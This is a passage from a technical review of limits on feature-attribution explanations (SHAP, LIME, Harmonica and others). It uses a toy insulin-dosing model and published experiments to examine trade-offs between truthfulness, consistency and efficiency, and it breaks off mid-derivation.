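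SHAP's function also has the smallest mean absolute error. If we multiply the difference between the model and any linear function by (xy − xz − yz)/3, the average over all masks is always 0.25, because the linear part cancels out. The multiplier's absolute value never exceeds 1, so every linear function has a mean absolute error of at least 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues use several of these measures, reporting interpretation error as a root mean square, a mean absolute error, and the share of masks where the explanation is off by at least 0.1. On the insulin table, the truthful explanation has the lowest root mean square error of any linear function. But it is off by at least 0.1 on every mask, while SHAP's function is off by that much on only a quarter of them.

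The choice of measure can change what the user learns about the effect of removing a sign, although the three explanations of this table happen to give A, B and C the same weights. Take the model that recommends 1 unit to patients with all three signs and nothing to anyone else. The zero function is exact for seven of the eight masks and gives each sign a weight of 0. The truthful linear explanation gives each sign a weight of 1/4. The function with the smallest worst-case error, −1/3 + (a + b + c)/3, gives each a weight of 1/3.

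### What "partial efficiency" leaves out

A truthful explanation gives the exact coefficients of the function's readable products, but it need not be exact for any input. The truthful explanation of the insulin table is exact for none. Exactness for some inputs does not imply truthfulness either, since SHAP's function is exact for six masks, including the patient's own, and is not truthful. Zhang and colleagues also call truthfulness partial efficiency, which could wrongly suggest that a truthful explanation must be exact for some inputs.

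A user who wants exactness for one particular input can still have it without giving up consistency. Suppose the truthful explanation is off by r for that input. We need to change its coefficients so that its output there moves by r. Every product is +1 or −1, so the change that adds least to the squared error moves each of the |K| readable coefficients by r/|K|. By the formula for the truthful gap, this costs

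|K| × (r/|K|)² = r²/|K|

For the patient with all three signs, r is 0.25 and a linear explanation has four coefficients, so the cost is about 0.016. The new explanation is

0.375 + 0.875a + 0.875b + 1.875c

It gives this patient exactly 4 units, and its mean squared error is 0.203 instead of 0.1875. Many doctors would gladly accept that.

Making an explanation exact for one input can increase its error much more. The model that outputs 1 only when all ten of its features are present has a truthful linear explanation with a mean squared error of about 0.001, but that explanation gives 0.011 for the full input. Making it exact for that input raises the error roughly 90 times, to about 0.09. The user has to decide whether exactness on that one output matters more than accuracy on the other 1,023.

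### Wrong masks and wrong coefficients

The uncertainty principle, which gave a minimum number of wrong masks earlier, also explains why truthfulness and exactness can compete. Let h be the difference between model and explanation. Let W be the number of masks where h is not zero, D the number of its non-zero Fourier coefficients, and M its largest absolute value. The principle is

W × D ≥ 2^n

and it has a short proof:

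1. Each coefficient of h is an average of 2^n numbers. Only W of them are non-zero, and none is larger than M in size, so the coefficient is at most WM/2^n in size.
2. At the mask where h has size M, it is a sum of D such coefficients with plus or minus signs. So M is at most D × WM/2^n.
3. Dividing by M gives the result.

Zhang and colleagues cite *Testing Booleanity and the Uncertainty Principle* (Gur and Tamuz, 2012) for this result. That paper derives it from a stronger inequality about entropy, a measure of how spread out a function is.

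On the insulin table, SHAP's function is wrong at two masks and in four coefficients (the constant and the three pairs), which gives the minimum product, 2 × 4 = 8. The truthful explanation gets the constant right, so it is wrong in only three coefficients, but it is wrong at all eight masks, which gives 8 × 3 = 24. Any explanation with three wrong coefficients must be wrong at three or more masks, because 2 × 3 is less than 8. A truthful linear explanation of this table therefore cannot be exact for six masks, which SHAP's function achieves only with an error in its constant.

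Zhang and colleagues present the principle as a trade-off between interpretation error and inconsistency, but D counts the coefficients in which the explanation differs from the model, not those in which two explanations differ from each other. A single explanation for all masks is perfectly consistent by their definition and can still have a large D. The principle also counts an error of a thousandth as a full error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting is too strict and prefer squared distances. But with squared distances, Parseval's identity makes the error over masks equal to the error over coefficients, so there is no trade-off between them.

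If the model has only short terms, we can get a better bound on the number of wrong masks. Suppose the longest product in h has d features. There are 2^(n−d) ways to fix the other n − d features. Each choice leaves a function of d features that still contains the longest product, because only a longer product could have cancelled it. Each of these functions is non-zero for at least one mask, so h is non-zero for at least 2^(n−d) masks.

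If a model's longest terms are pairs, every linear explanation is wrong for at least a quarter of all masks, no matter how many features there are. For a 20-word sentence, that is at least 262,144 masks. SHAP's function reaches this minimum on the insulin table.

Conversely, an explanation that is wrong for very few masks must have many wrong coefficients. *VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) strengthens the classical principle for functions that are always 0 or 1, such as an error of exactly one unit at a few masks and zero elsewhere. With 16 features and three such masks, the classical principle requires at least 21,846 wrong coefficients and the newer theorem requires at least 32,768, so adding a few terms to the explanation would not correct such an error.

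### The readable class decides what counts as best

The truthful gap does not measure anything outside the readable class, so a guarantee of truthfulness means little until the user knows which terms the class allows. If the class contains only constants, the truthful explanation of the insulin table is 2.25 units for everyone.

Under many natural definitions of readability, the readable functions do not form a subspace. If readable functions can have at most ten terms, for example, the sum of two of them may have more than ten. Similarly, adding two small decision trees can produce a tree with many more branches.

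If an explanation of the insulin table can use at most five Fourier terms, including pairs, then by Parseval's identity the best one keeps the five largest coefficients. The constant and the three single signs have the four largest, but the three pairs tie for fifth, so there are three best explanations, each with a mean squared error of 0.125. For the patient with all three signs, removing C lowers the dose by 2 units in the explanation that includes xy and by 1.5 units in the other two. Without a rule for breaking the tie, an algorithm could return different explanations each time it runs.

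Zhang and colleagues' definition allows the readable functions to be only part of a larger subspace. In this example, that subspace must contain all the single signs and pairs, and the truthful explanation is the model itself, which has seven terms. No function with five terms is truthful, so no readable explanation can be, and the smallest possible gap is 0.125.

### The weights of the masks

The result also depends on treating all masks equally. If each sign is present with probability p, the formula from Marichal and Mathonet gives

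p² + a + b + (3 − 2p)c

as the best linear explanation of the insulin table. As p approaches 0, this becomes a + b + 3c, which is exact for patients with at most one sign. At p = ½ it is the truthful explanation. As p approaches 1, it becomes 1 + a + b + c, which is exact for patients with at least two signs.

As the other two signs become more common, C's weight falls from 3, its effect for a patient with neither of them, to 1, its effect for a patient with both. All of these functions are consistent, and each has the smallest mean squared error under its own weights.

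Zhang and colleagues define truthfulness with equal weights for all masks, but they consider it unnecessary in practice to explain a model over all of them, and usually measure interpretation error only near the original input. For the full insulin mask and the three masks that remove one sign, the explanation 1 + a + b + c has no error, while the truthful explanation has a mean squared error of 0.1875. So a consistent explanation with a large truthful gap can be better than the truthful one by their own measure of quality.

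In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju argue that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one first chooses a neighbourhood, meaning a set of weighted inputs. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each fit a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and in how they measure the error there.

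Under the earlier "no free lunch" theorem, every explanation has some neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any readable function can achieve. The proof uses a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation is furthest from the model. The printed version samples inputs along a straight line to that point, which makes no sense for masks, but a neighbourhood containing only the original mask and the worst one also works.

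The theorem applies to any readable class, including ten-term functions and small trees. But it shows only that every explanation does badly somewhere, and the new neighbourhood needs just one bad input. A separate argument, which again gives the impossible trinity theorem, shows that no explanation is best everywhere. In a neighbourhood with a single mask, a constant function can match the model exactly. An explanation that was best in every neighbourhood would therefore have no error at any mask, so it would be the model itself.

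Han and colleagues also found in an experiment that which methods did best depended on how they changed the input. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy and used several methods to find the least important features for 100 test cases. Changing these features should barely affect the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

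If the model is itself readable and errors at all masks count, the model is the best explanation under every error measure, with an error of zero, so the choice of measure does not matter. Truthfulness is therefore the best outcome on every measure only when efficiency and consistency do not conflict.

### A guarantee about the decision instead of the dose

Some users care less about the model's exact output than about the decision it leads to. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a guarantee for them. The explanation is a set of important features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest SHAP values. The method runs the model with only these features present, records the predicted class, and then measures how often the prediction stays the same when up to r of the removed features are restored. Jin and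 colleagues call this share the stability rate, and they call an explanation with a rate of 100% "hard stable".

Suppose a dose of 3 units or more counts as high. The model recommends a high dose for C alone, and adding A, B or both never changes this, so the explanation "C" is hard stable. It is short, never wrong about the decision, and applies to all four masks that include C. The explanation "A" is much worse. The model recommends a low dose for A alone but a high dose for the other three masks that include A, so the stability rate for r = 2 is 25%.

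An earlier method, MuS, could prove hard stability only after replacing the model with its average output over randomly masked inputs. The guarantee applied to this averaged model, which is usually less accurate than the original. If the averaging keeps each feature with probability 0.25, the guarantee covers at most two added features.

Jin and colleagues instead estimate the stability rate by sampling. They draw N masks at random from those that add up to r features, run the original model and count how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality,

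N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

masks are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 10 percentage points and 90% confidence, 150 masks are enough. This number does not depend on how many features the input has or on what kind of model it is.

They also offer a test for hard stability. If the prediction stays the same for all 150 sampled masks, then with 90% confidence at most about 1.5% of the possible additions would change it. This guarantee is weaker than hard stability, which allows no exceptions, and the difference matters when features interact. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation keeps 49, and the prediction changes only if two particular patches both return. When up to ten patches return at random, they include that pair only about 0.4% of the time. A sample of 150 masks would miss this interaction more than half the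 time.

The random draws also favour large additions. In the same example, about 93% of the possible masks add exactly ten patches, so the stability rate for r = 10 gives little information about the effect of adding one or two patches. Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of calculating a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest. They also acknowledge that their results depend on how they remove features and on the cut-off that turns scores into a set of features.

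Stability can also be trivial. An explanation that includes every feature is always hard stable, because no features are left to add. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) raises the same problem for Anchors, which is unrelated to Harmonica-anchor. This rule-based method adds features to a rule until the rule is precise enough. Other measures called stability have similar weaknesses. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) studies how well a method separates important features from each other over repeated runs, and notes that a completely unfaithful method can score highest.

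Even a short, stable explanation does not tell the doctor what happens without C, because the guarantee for "C" covers only patients who have C. The guarantee also does not make explanations consistent, since it limits changes in the model's prediction while the explanation stays fixed. Sarpong and Commey list certifying the explanations themselves as an open problem. This would mean proving that small changes to an input cannot change its attributions much. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which provides stability guarantees for explanations based on a network's internal parts, warns that readers could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

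The sampling method can also check other properties, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any yes-or-no question about a random mask. A user with a consistent explanation function could choose a tolerance, such as half a unit of insulin, and check 150 fresh masks to estimate how often the explanation stays within it. The user could also weight the masks to match the patients in the clinic. With equal weights on the insulin table, the truthful explanation is within half a unit for 75% of masks, and 0.5 + a + b + 2c, which is not truthful, is within half a unit for all of them. A doctor for whom half a unit makes no difference should therefore choose the second explanation.

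## What measurements on trained models show

The insulin table is invented, so it cannot show how large these errors are in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments on this question. They trained convolutional neural networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from the SST-2 dataset and longer reviews from IMDb. For images, they used ResNet-101, a ready-made network, on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures.

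Each method explained the network's output for one input, and the explanation function was then compared with the network's outputs for masked versions of that input. The masks removed words from SST-2 sentences, whole sentences from IMDb reviews, and regions from images divided into 16 regions. The radius is the largest number of features a mask may remove. An image has 17 masks within radius 1, 2,517 within radius 4, and 65,536 in total.

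The table gives the root mean square error within radius 1 and over all masks. Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients to pairs of features.

| Method | Highest order | SST-2, radius 1 | SST-2, all | IMDb, radius 1 | IMDb, all | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
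| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.113 | 0.287 | 0.123 | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.511 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 0.087 | 0.271 | 0.118 | 0.232 | 1.368 | 3.214 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.227 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.060 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 |

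SHAP's errors also measure its inconsistency. If we recalculate SHAP for a masked input, the new explanation matches the model's output on that input exactly. So wherever the original explanation is off by 0.1, the two explanations disagree by 0.1 about the same output. On SST-2, the original explanation is off by at least 0.1 for 18% of masks within radius 1, 48% within radius 4 and 70% of all masks. On ImageNet, the share is 29% within radius 1 and 74% of all masks. The conflict between consistency and efficiency is therefore not confined to rare inputs in these networks.

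A consistent explanation avoids the disagreement but still has errors. Third-order Harmonica is off by at least 0.1 for half of all ImageNet masks, even with up to 697 terms for an image.

### How much of Harmonica's lead comes from its method

Harmonica has the lowest error over all masks on every dataset, but the comparison with LIME and SHAP is uneven because Harmonica uses more terms. For an image, LIME and SHAP each use 17 terms, second-order Harmonica uses 137 and third-order Harmonica uses 697. The tables have no results for first-order Harmonica, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra terms.

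Faith-Shap is a fairer comparison for second-order Harmonica because both have the same terms. Over all masks, Harmonica's error is lower than Faith-Shap's by 39% on SST-2, 31% on IMDb and 19% on ImageNet. The direction of this result was largely predictable, because Harmonica fits masks drawn with equal probability and the test weights them equally. With enough samples, no other second-order function could have a lower error on this test.

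Near the original input, the ranking can change. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image experiment with other networks and other ways of filling in removed regions:

| Image experiment | SHAP, radius 1 | Third-order Harmonica, radius 1 | SHAP, all masks | Third-order Harmonica, all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.312 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.238 | 0.132 |
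| VGG16 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.129 |
| Average pixel as baseline | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.236 | 0.116 |
| Blurred image as baseline | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.022 |

Within radius 1, SHAP beats third-order Harmonica in three of the five experiments, with a fortieth of the terms. In those three, SHAP is the better choice for finding out what happens if one region disappears.

The last two rows also show how much the removal rule matters. Blurring regions instead of replacing them with the average pixel cuts both methods' errors over all masks to about a fifth. A blurred region keeps some of its content, so the network's output probably changes less and there is less to explain. The smaller errors therefore don't mean that the explanations are five times better. An error of 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing how much the output varies, so the share of variation that Kang and colleagues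 report is more informative.

Harmonica's shorter running time is also weak evidence, because it ran the model on many masks in parallel, while SHAP and LIME ran it on one mask at a time. On SST-2, with 2,000 samples each, Harmonica took 225 seconds at second order, SHAP took 1,235 and LIME took 1,499.

### The 31.8-fold reduction

The paper's abstract reports an interpretation error "up to 31.8 times lower" than that of alternative techniques. The text attributes this figure to a comparison between Harmonica-anchor with nine anchors and integrated gradients on ImageNet within radius 1, but the paper's tables give errors of 0.0430 and 0.2322 for these methods, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio of 31.8 comes from the comparison with integrated Hessians, whose error is 1.3681.

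Integrated Hessians is a very weak baseline. The output is apparently the probability of the predicted class, so a constant prediction of ½ would never be off by more than 0.5. Even integrated gradients has an error slightly above 0.5 over all masks. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to divide up one output, not to predict the effect of removing whole regions. SHAP is the best competing method within radius 1, and using nine anchors gives an error 2.8 times smaller than SHAP's.

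The large gain claimed at radius 1 is also less meaningful because a linear function with 17 numbers can match the model exactly there, while nine second-order explanations use 1,233. Harmonica-anchor also covers distant masks, where this linear function may be badly wrong, but its advantage is smaller when measured over all masks. With five anchors, its error over all masks is 0.146, and Faith-Shap's is about 1.4 times as large.

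The anchor experiments are a more useful measure of the trade-off. On SST-2, using three second-order explanations instead of one reduces the error over all masks from 0.099 to 0.075, and using five barely changes it further. Within radius 16, nine anchors give a slightly higher error than five (0.0726 against 0.0715), probably because each explanation has fewer masks to learn from.

The constrained version penalizes differences between the explanations. With five anchors, its error on SST-2 was 0.081 at the weakest penalty tested and 0.088 at the strongest, still below the 0.099 of a single explanation. This suggests that the explanations can become more alike with a modest increase in error. The tables do not show how much the explanations still differed, so we cannot tell how much the stronger penalty improved consistency.

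### Scores for truthfulness

Zhang and colleagues also report truthful gaps, counting all products up to order three as readable:

| Method | IMDb | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, second order | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Harmonica, third order | 0.174 | 0.246 |
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |
| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.438 | 1.848 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.948 | 175.368 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 7.005 | 0.474 |
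| Faith-Shap | 15.528 | 0.430 |

These results favour third-order Harmonica, but the test measures nearly the same error that this method minimizes. The gap counts errors in the coefficients that third-order Harmonica estimates. A linear explanation has no terms for pairs or triples, so all the model's coefficients for them count as errors. On ImageNet, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both beat second-order Harmonica, so only the third-order version leads.

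A bigger problem is that the numbers are too large to be truthful gaps, unless the table leaves out a scale factor. A truthful gap is one part of the mean squared error, so it cannot exceed that error. For outputs between 0 and 1, a function that always returns ½ has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. A truthful gap of 0.540, the score listed for second-order Harmonica on IMDb, would make Harmonica worse than that function, although its typical error on the same reviews is about 0.05.

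A likely cause is the appendix's formula for estimating the gap, which squares the sum of the coefficient errors instead of summing their squares. Errors with opposite signs then cancel, and many small errors with the same sign can produce a very large total.

On the insulin table, SHAP's function has coefficient errors of 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.25, which is the correct order-three gap. The appendix's formula gives zero because the errors add up to zero. For the truthful linear explanation, the formula gives 0.0625, but the correct gap is 0.1875. SHAP's function therefore ranks first under the formula when it should rank second.

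The formula measures something closer to efficiency than to truthfulness. Every product is +1 at the original input, so the coefficient errors add up to the difference between the outputs of the truthful third-order explanation and the explanation under test at that input. Efficient explanations all give the model's own output there, so SHAP and Faith-Shap should have identical scores if calculated exactly. On IMDb, however, their scores are 1.390 and 15.528. The gap must come from errors in estimating the explanations or the scores, so the table is poor evidence about which method is more truthful. The interpretation errors do not depend on this formula.

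### Checking the polynomial tests

The appendix's tests on polynomials with three features can be checked by hand. At third order, the polynomial is

x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4 − x₁x₂/5 + x₁x₃/6 − x₂x₃/7 + x₁x₂x₃/8

and the results show Shapley-Taylor failing at six of eight masks, where it should be exact. If a removed feature takes the value 0, the definition in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) makes the third-order terms the polynomial's own seven coefficients.

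The printed errors come from the wrong single-feature terms. We can reproduce all eight printed outputs by using 0.525, −0.463 and 0.304 for the three features, the correct coefficients for the pairs, and 0.176 for the triple. The first three numbers are ordinary Shapley values, which each include a third of the triple's coefficient and shares of the pairs' coefficients. The value 0.176 makes the total correct at the full mask.

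According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), Shapley-Taylor's interaction distribution axiom requires that, at third order, a joint effect of three features go entirely to the term for those three features.

SHAP's row has a different mistake. The masks code a removed feature as −1, but the Shapley values treat it as 0. If both used −1, SHAP's function would match the polynomial at the empty mask as well as the full one. In the printed table, SHAP's function is −0.365 at the empty mask, while the polynomial is −0.718.

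### Later measurements of local error

No independent group appears to have repeated the Harmonica experiments. The closest later evidence comes from Kang and colleagues. They did not test Harmonica, but their tests on language models support the general finding that linear explanations miss much of a network's behaviour.

Studies of tabular data usually measure how well an explanation fits the samples near one input. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's explanations had a median local R² of 0.545, with nearby samples weighted more heavily, and a fifth had an R² below 0.5. Grouping each numerical feature into three bins of equal width changed LIME's weight for age by more than rerunning LIME did. The median fit hardly changed, so a stable fit does not guarantee stable weights.

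More flexible explanations again do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaced LIME's linear function with a nonlinear one and changed how nearby inputs are sampled. The new method had a significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. Because both parts changed, the result does not show how much the extra flexibility contributed.

Other tests check only whether an explanation ranks the features correctly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank correlation on which random weights score about zero. On Californian house prices, SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 across several models that fit the data about equally well. On wine quality they averaged only 0.29 and 0.31, so scores on one dataset don't reliably predict scores on another.

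*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and scores the effect on predictions. For XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, both SHAP and LIME scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82. Neither kind of test would detect the doctor's mistake, because C is the most important sign in the insulin table.

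### How far explanations move between inputs

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures inconsistency directly by comparing the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Its score, regularity, is the average cosine similarity between an input's weights and those of its neighbours. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional. On the insulin table, the Shapley weights for all three signs have a similarity of 0.58 with the weights for A and B, and 0.88 with those for each of the other two pairs, so their regularity is 0.78. The score ignores the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight at one neighbour would not lower it.

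A low score can also reflect a real change in the model's behaviour. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of image models, describes one measure that takes the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, and another, local surrogate stability, that penalizes a changing explanation only if the model's behaviour has stayed the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reviews similar scores that divide the change in an explanation by the change in the model's output or its internal representation. Such measures would penalize SHAP's changing weights on the insulin table less because the dose changes too, but the weights are still inconsistent under the definition of consistency.

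Random sampling can also make explanations differ. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten regions. The average agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the random samples changed between runs, so the disagreement is noise. A comparison between two inputs needs to subtract this noise before counting the rest as inconsistency.

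*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives upper bounds on how far attributions can shift when the input or the model changes slightly. These bounds limit the worst case but don't measure how much the weights of a typical trained model move. No later study appears to have measured that movement from mask to mask for SHAP or LIME, so the errors from 2023 remain the best evidence on it, at least for SHAP.

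### Whether anyone is misled

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) comes closest to testing what happens when someone reuses an explanation. It applies explanations of positive decisions to other cases in the test set. In the FICO credit data, LIME's explanations wrongly predicted a positive decision for 19.8% of the cases the model classified as negative. The figure was 15.7% for a German credit dataset and 3.3% for a loan dataset.

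The study's rule-based explanations made no such errors, because each gives a condition under which the model always decides positively. This guarantee limits them to fewer cases, and an applicant who does not meet the condition learns nothing from it. The test also applies one applicant's explanation to another, which is a stricter requirement than consistency across the masks of a single applicant.

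In this experiment a computer applied the explanations, and a person might be more careful or make different mistakes. No published study appears to have tested whether people who see two explanations of one model are misled by the change in weights, so the doctor who subtracts C's weight and expects 2 units of insulin is still a hypothetical case. Researchers did over-interpret weights in the cancer-trial study, where they took near-zero Shapley values to mean a lack of effect, but that study did not involve two conflicting explanations.

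## Whether the conflict reaches beyond feature removal

All of Zhang and colleagues' experiments remove features from an input, and most of the explanations in them are sums of weights. The proof of the impossible trinity relies on neither, but it does require choosing a class of readable functions, and a better choice might remove the conflict. Other researchers have proved limits on explanations using quite different definitions, without masking features and sometimes without a fixed class of readable functions.

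### One score per feature leaves no room for a constant

A saliency map gives each input feature a score, such as one score per pixel of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, studied these maps for neural networks made of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the possible inputs into regions, and inside region i its output is

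f(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where wᵢ contains one weight per feature and bᵢ is a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two properties of a map:

- Weak dependence: the map is the same for every input in a region and depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ.
- Completeness: a fixed rule can recover the model's output from the map and the input, whatever the model and the input are.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence is consistency within one region. The result holds even though completeness is looser here than efficiency, since the scores don't have to add up to the output.

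Suppose a model calculates a dose from a glucose reading x. The dose is 0 up to a reading of 5 and 0.8x − 4 units above that, so it is 4 units at a reading of 10. The slope is 0.8 at every reading above 5, and a doctor can correctly use it to see how much the dose rises with each extra point. But a model that gives 0.8x − 3 units has the same slope and gives 5 units at a reading of 10, so no rule can recover both doses from the slope and the reading alone. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 recovers the first model's dose, giving a score of 4 at a reading of 10. But its score is 8 at a reading of 15, even though both readings are in the same region.

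In the general proof, a linear function of D features has D + 1 parameters, but a map has only D scores, so two different linear functions must share a map. The rule would then have to return both functions' outputs throughout a region, which is impossible because different linear functions can't agree everywhere in it.

This proof has a gap because one real number can encode two. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. A single score could store both the slope and the constant this way, so the map would satisfy both definitions. The proof works if we also require the scores to change continuously with the parameters, which rules out this encoding. Nobody could read such a score, so this result also depends on an assumption about readability, which Srinivas and Fleuret do not state.

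Their own example shows how a complete method can rank features differently within one region. The model gives x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the point (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The second feature seems more important at one point and the first at the other, yet at both points the output is three times as sensitive to x₁. Their function drops to zero everywhere else, which a ReLU network cannot do because its output never jumps. But the function

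x₁ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 max(0, x₂ − 1)

is one that a ReLU network can compute. It matches their model in both regions and gets the same scores. Defenders of exactness would reply that the scores divide up the whole change from the baseline, and that x₂ did contribute more at the start.

### Adding the constants back

Srinivas and Fleuret restore both properties by giving scores to the network's biases, the constants that its units add to their inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the gradient times the input. A network with biases can be treated the same way if we regard each bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. This gives

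f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where b lists the biases, ∇ₓf is the gradient with respect to the features and ∇_b f is the gradient with respect to the biases. Each bias's contribution to the second product is constant within a region. For the glucose model at a reading of 10, the formula gives 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 units.

Adding a single number to the map would also work. Within a region, the contributions of all the biases add up to bᵢ, so a map that includes bᵢ is complete and weakly dependent. The conflict inside a region therefore arises only because the map's format has no place for a constant. SHAP and LIME avoid it because their explanation functions include one, φ₀. It is harder to explain the model across regions, because each region needs different numbers, and weak dependence doesn't require a single explanation to cover them all.

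Completeness also does not ensure that users can answer their question from the scores. For the model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the full set of gradients at x = 2 attributes the entire output to a bias and nothing to x, whereas integrated gradients attributes it all to x. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores of many biases into a single picture, called FullGrad. They acknowledge that FullGrad, like any other saliency map, cannot have both properties, but it did better than the other maps they tested at identifying unimportant pixels in ImageNet pictures.

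### Readability as program length

We can avoid depending on one format by allowing every kind of explanation and limiting only its length. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. The choice of programming language changes this number by at most a constant. A readable explanation can then be a formula, a decision tree or any other program of at most k bits.

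Rao proves that an explanation must differ from the model on at least one input if it is less complex than the model by more than a constant. If the two matched on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation. The proof works even without the constant. The result is a case of the impossible trinity in which the readable class is short programs.

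The new class changes which models are hard to explain. A linear explanation captures nothing of a model that checks whether an even number of 20 features are missing, but a one-line program computes it exactly. However, short programs can be hard to understand. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random to any reader. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so a user usually cannot find out how much simpler an explanation is than the model.

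### How large the error is, and whether anyone meets it

Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output. If the model outputs doses in whole units, a simpler explanation must be off by at least one unit for some input. If a dose can be any real number, two doses can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero.

Like the "no free lunch" theorem, Rao's result guarantees only that an input with an error exists, and that input might never occur in use. Suppose a dosing model follows a short rule for ordinary patients and uses a large table of arbitrary doses for patients who weigh more than 1,000 kilograms. The short rule is far simpler than the model, but it matches the model for every patient a clinic would see.

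Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has a positive expected error over the inputs that occur in use. The example contradicts this. In the proof, Rao argues that if the claim were false, the short rule plus a list of corrections would describe the model more briefly than its shortest program, but the list of corrections is what makes the model's description long.

In a further theorem, Rao claims that for almost all random functions with n yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be true for the longest of these explanations. A program could store 60% of the function's table and, for every other input, give the more common of the remaining outputs. It would be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs.

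The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that a given one matches a random function on three quarters of the inputs. The product is small only for programs up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20 features, that limit is about 189,000 bits. A linear explanation with 21 weights stored at 32 bits each takes only 672 bits, so the corrected theorem still rules out good linear explanations of almost every random function.

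But trained networks are far from random functions. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A table of its yes-or-no outputs for all masks of a 40-word sentence has 1.1 trillion entries, and describing a random function on those masks usually takes about that many bits. The network's function on those masks is therefore much simpler than a typical random one, although it may still be too complex to read.

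Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones, which would support methods such as LIME. For a model whose output changes at a limited rate, a constant is accurate enough in a very small neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small pieces and uses a program that returns the right constant for each. However, Rao does not count the bits needed to store those constants. If those bits were left out of an explanation's length, a neighbourhood covering every input would have a short explanation too, which would contradict Rao's claim that global explanations must grow exponentially with the number of features.

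### Complete faithfulness for one input at a time

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, do not require consistency at all. The explanation can be a different text for every input. They argue that the following four conditions cannot hold together:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable.
- Its explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour.

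Suzuki and Wang criticize Zhang and colleagues for covering only removal-based explanations and for having to specify the readable class separately. The first complaint applies more to the setting of Zhang and colleagues' paper than to its proof. The second is fair, because a theorem about linear functions does not cover other kinds of explanation. Suzuki and Wang require only that an interpretable explanation be short, though they still have to fix in advance a program that interprets explanations. A short text can be incomprehensible, but that does not matter for an impossibility proof, which only has to show that no short explanation exists.

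In their setting, a model assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each output y for an input x. An explanation eₓ is completely faithful if the fixed program can calculate all these probabilities from it as precisely as we like. The inequality is

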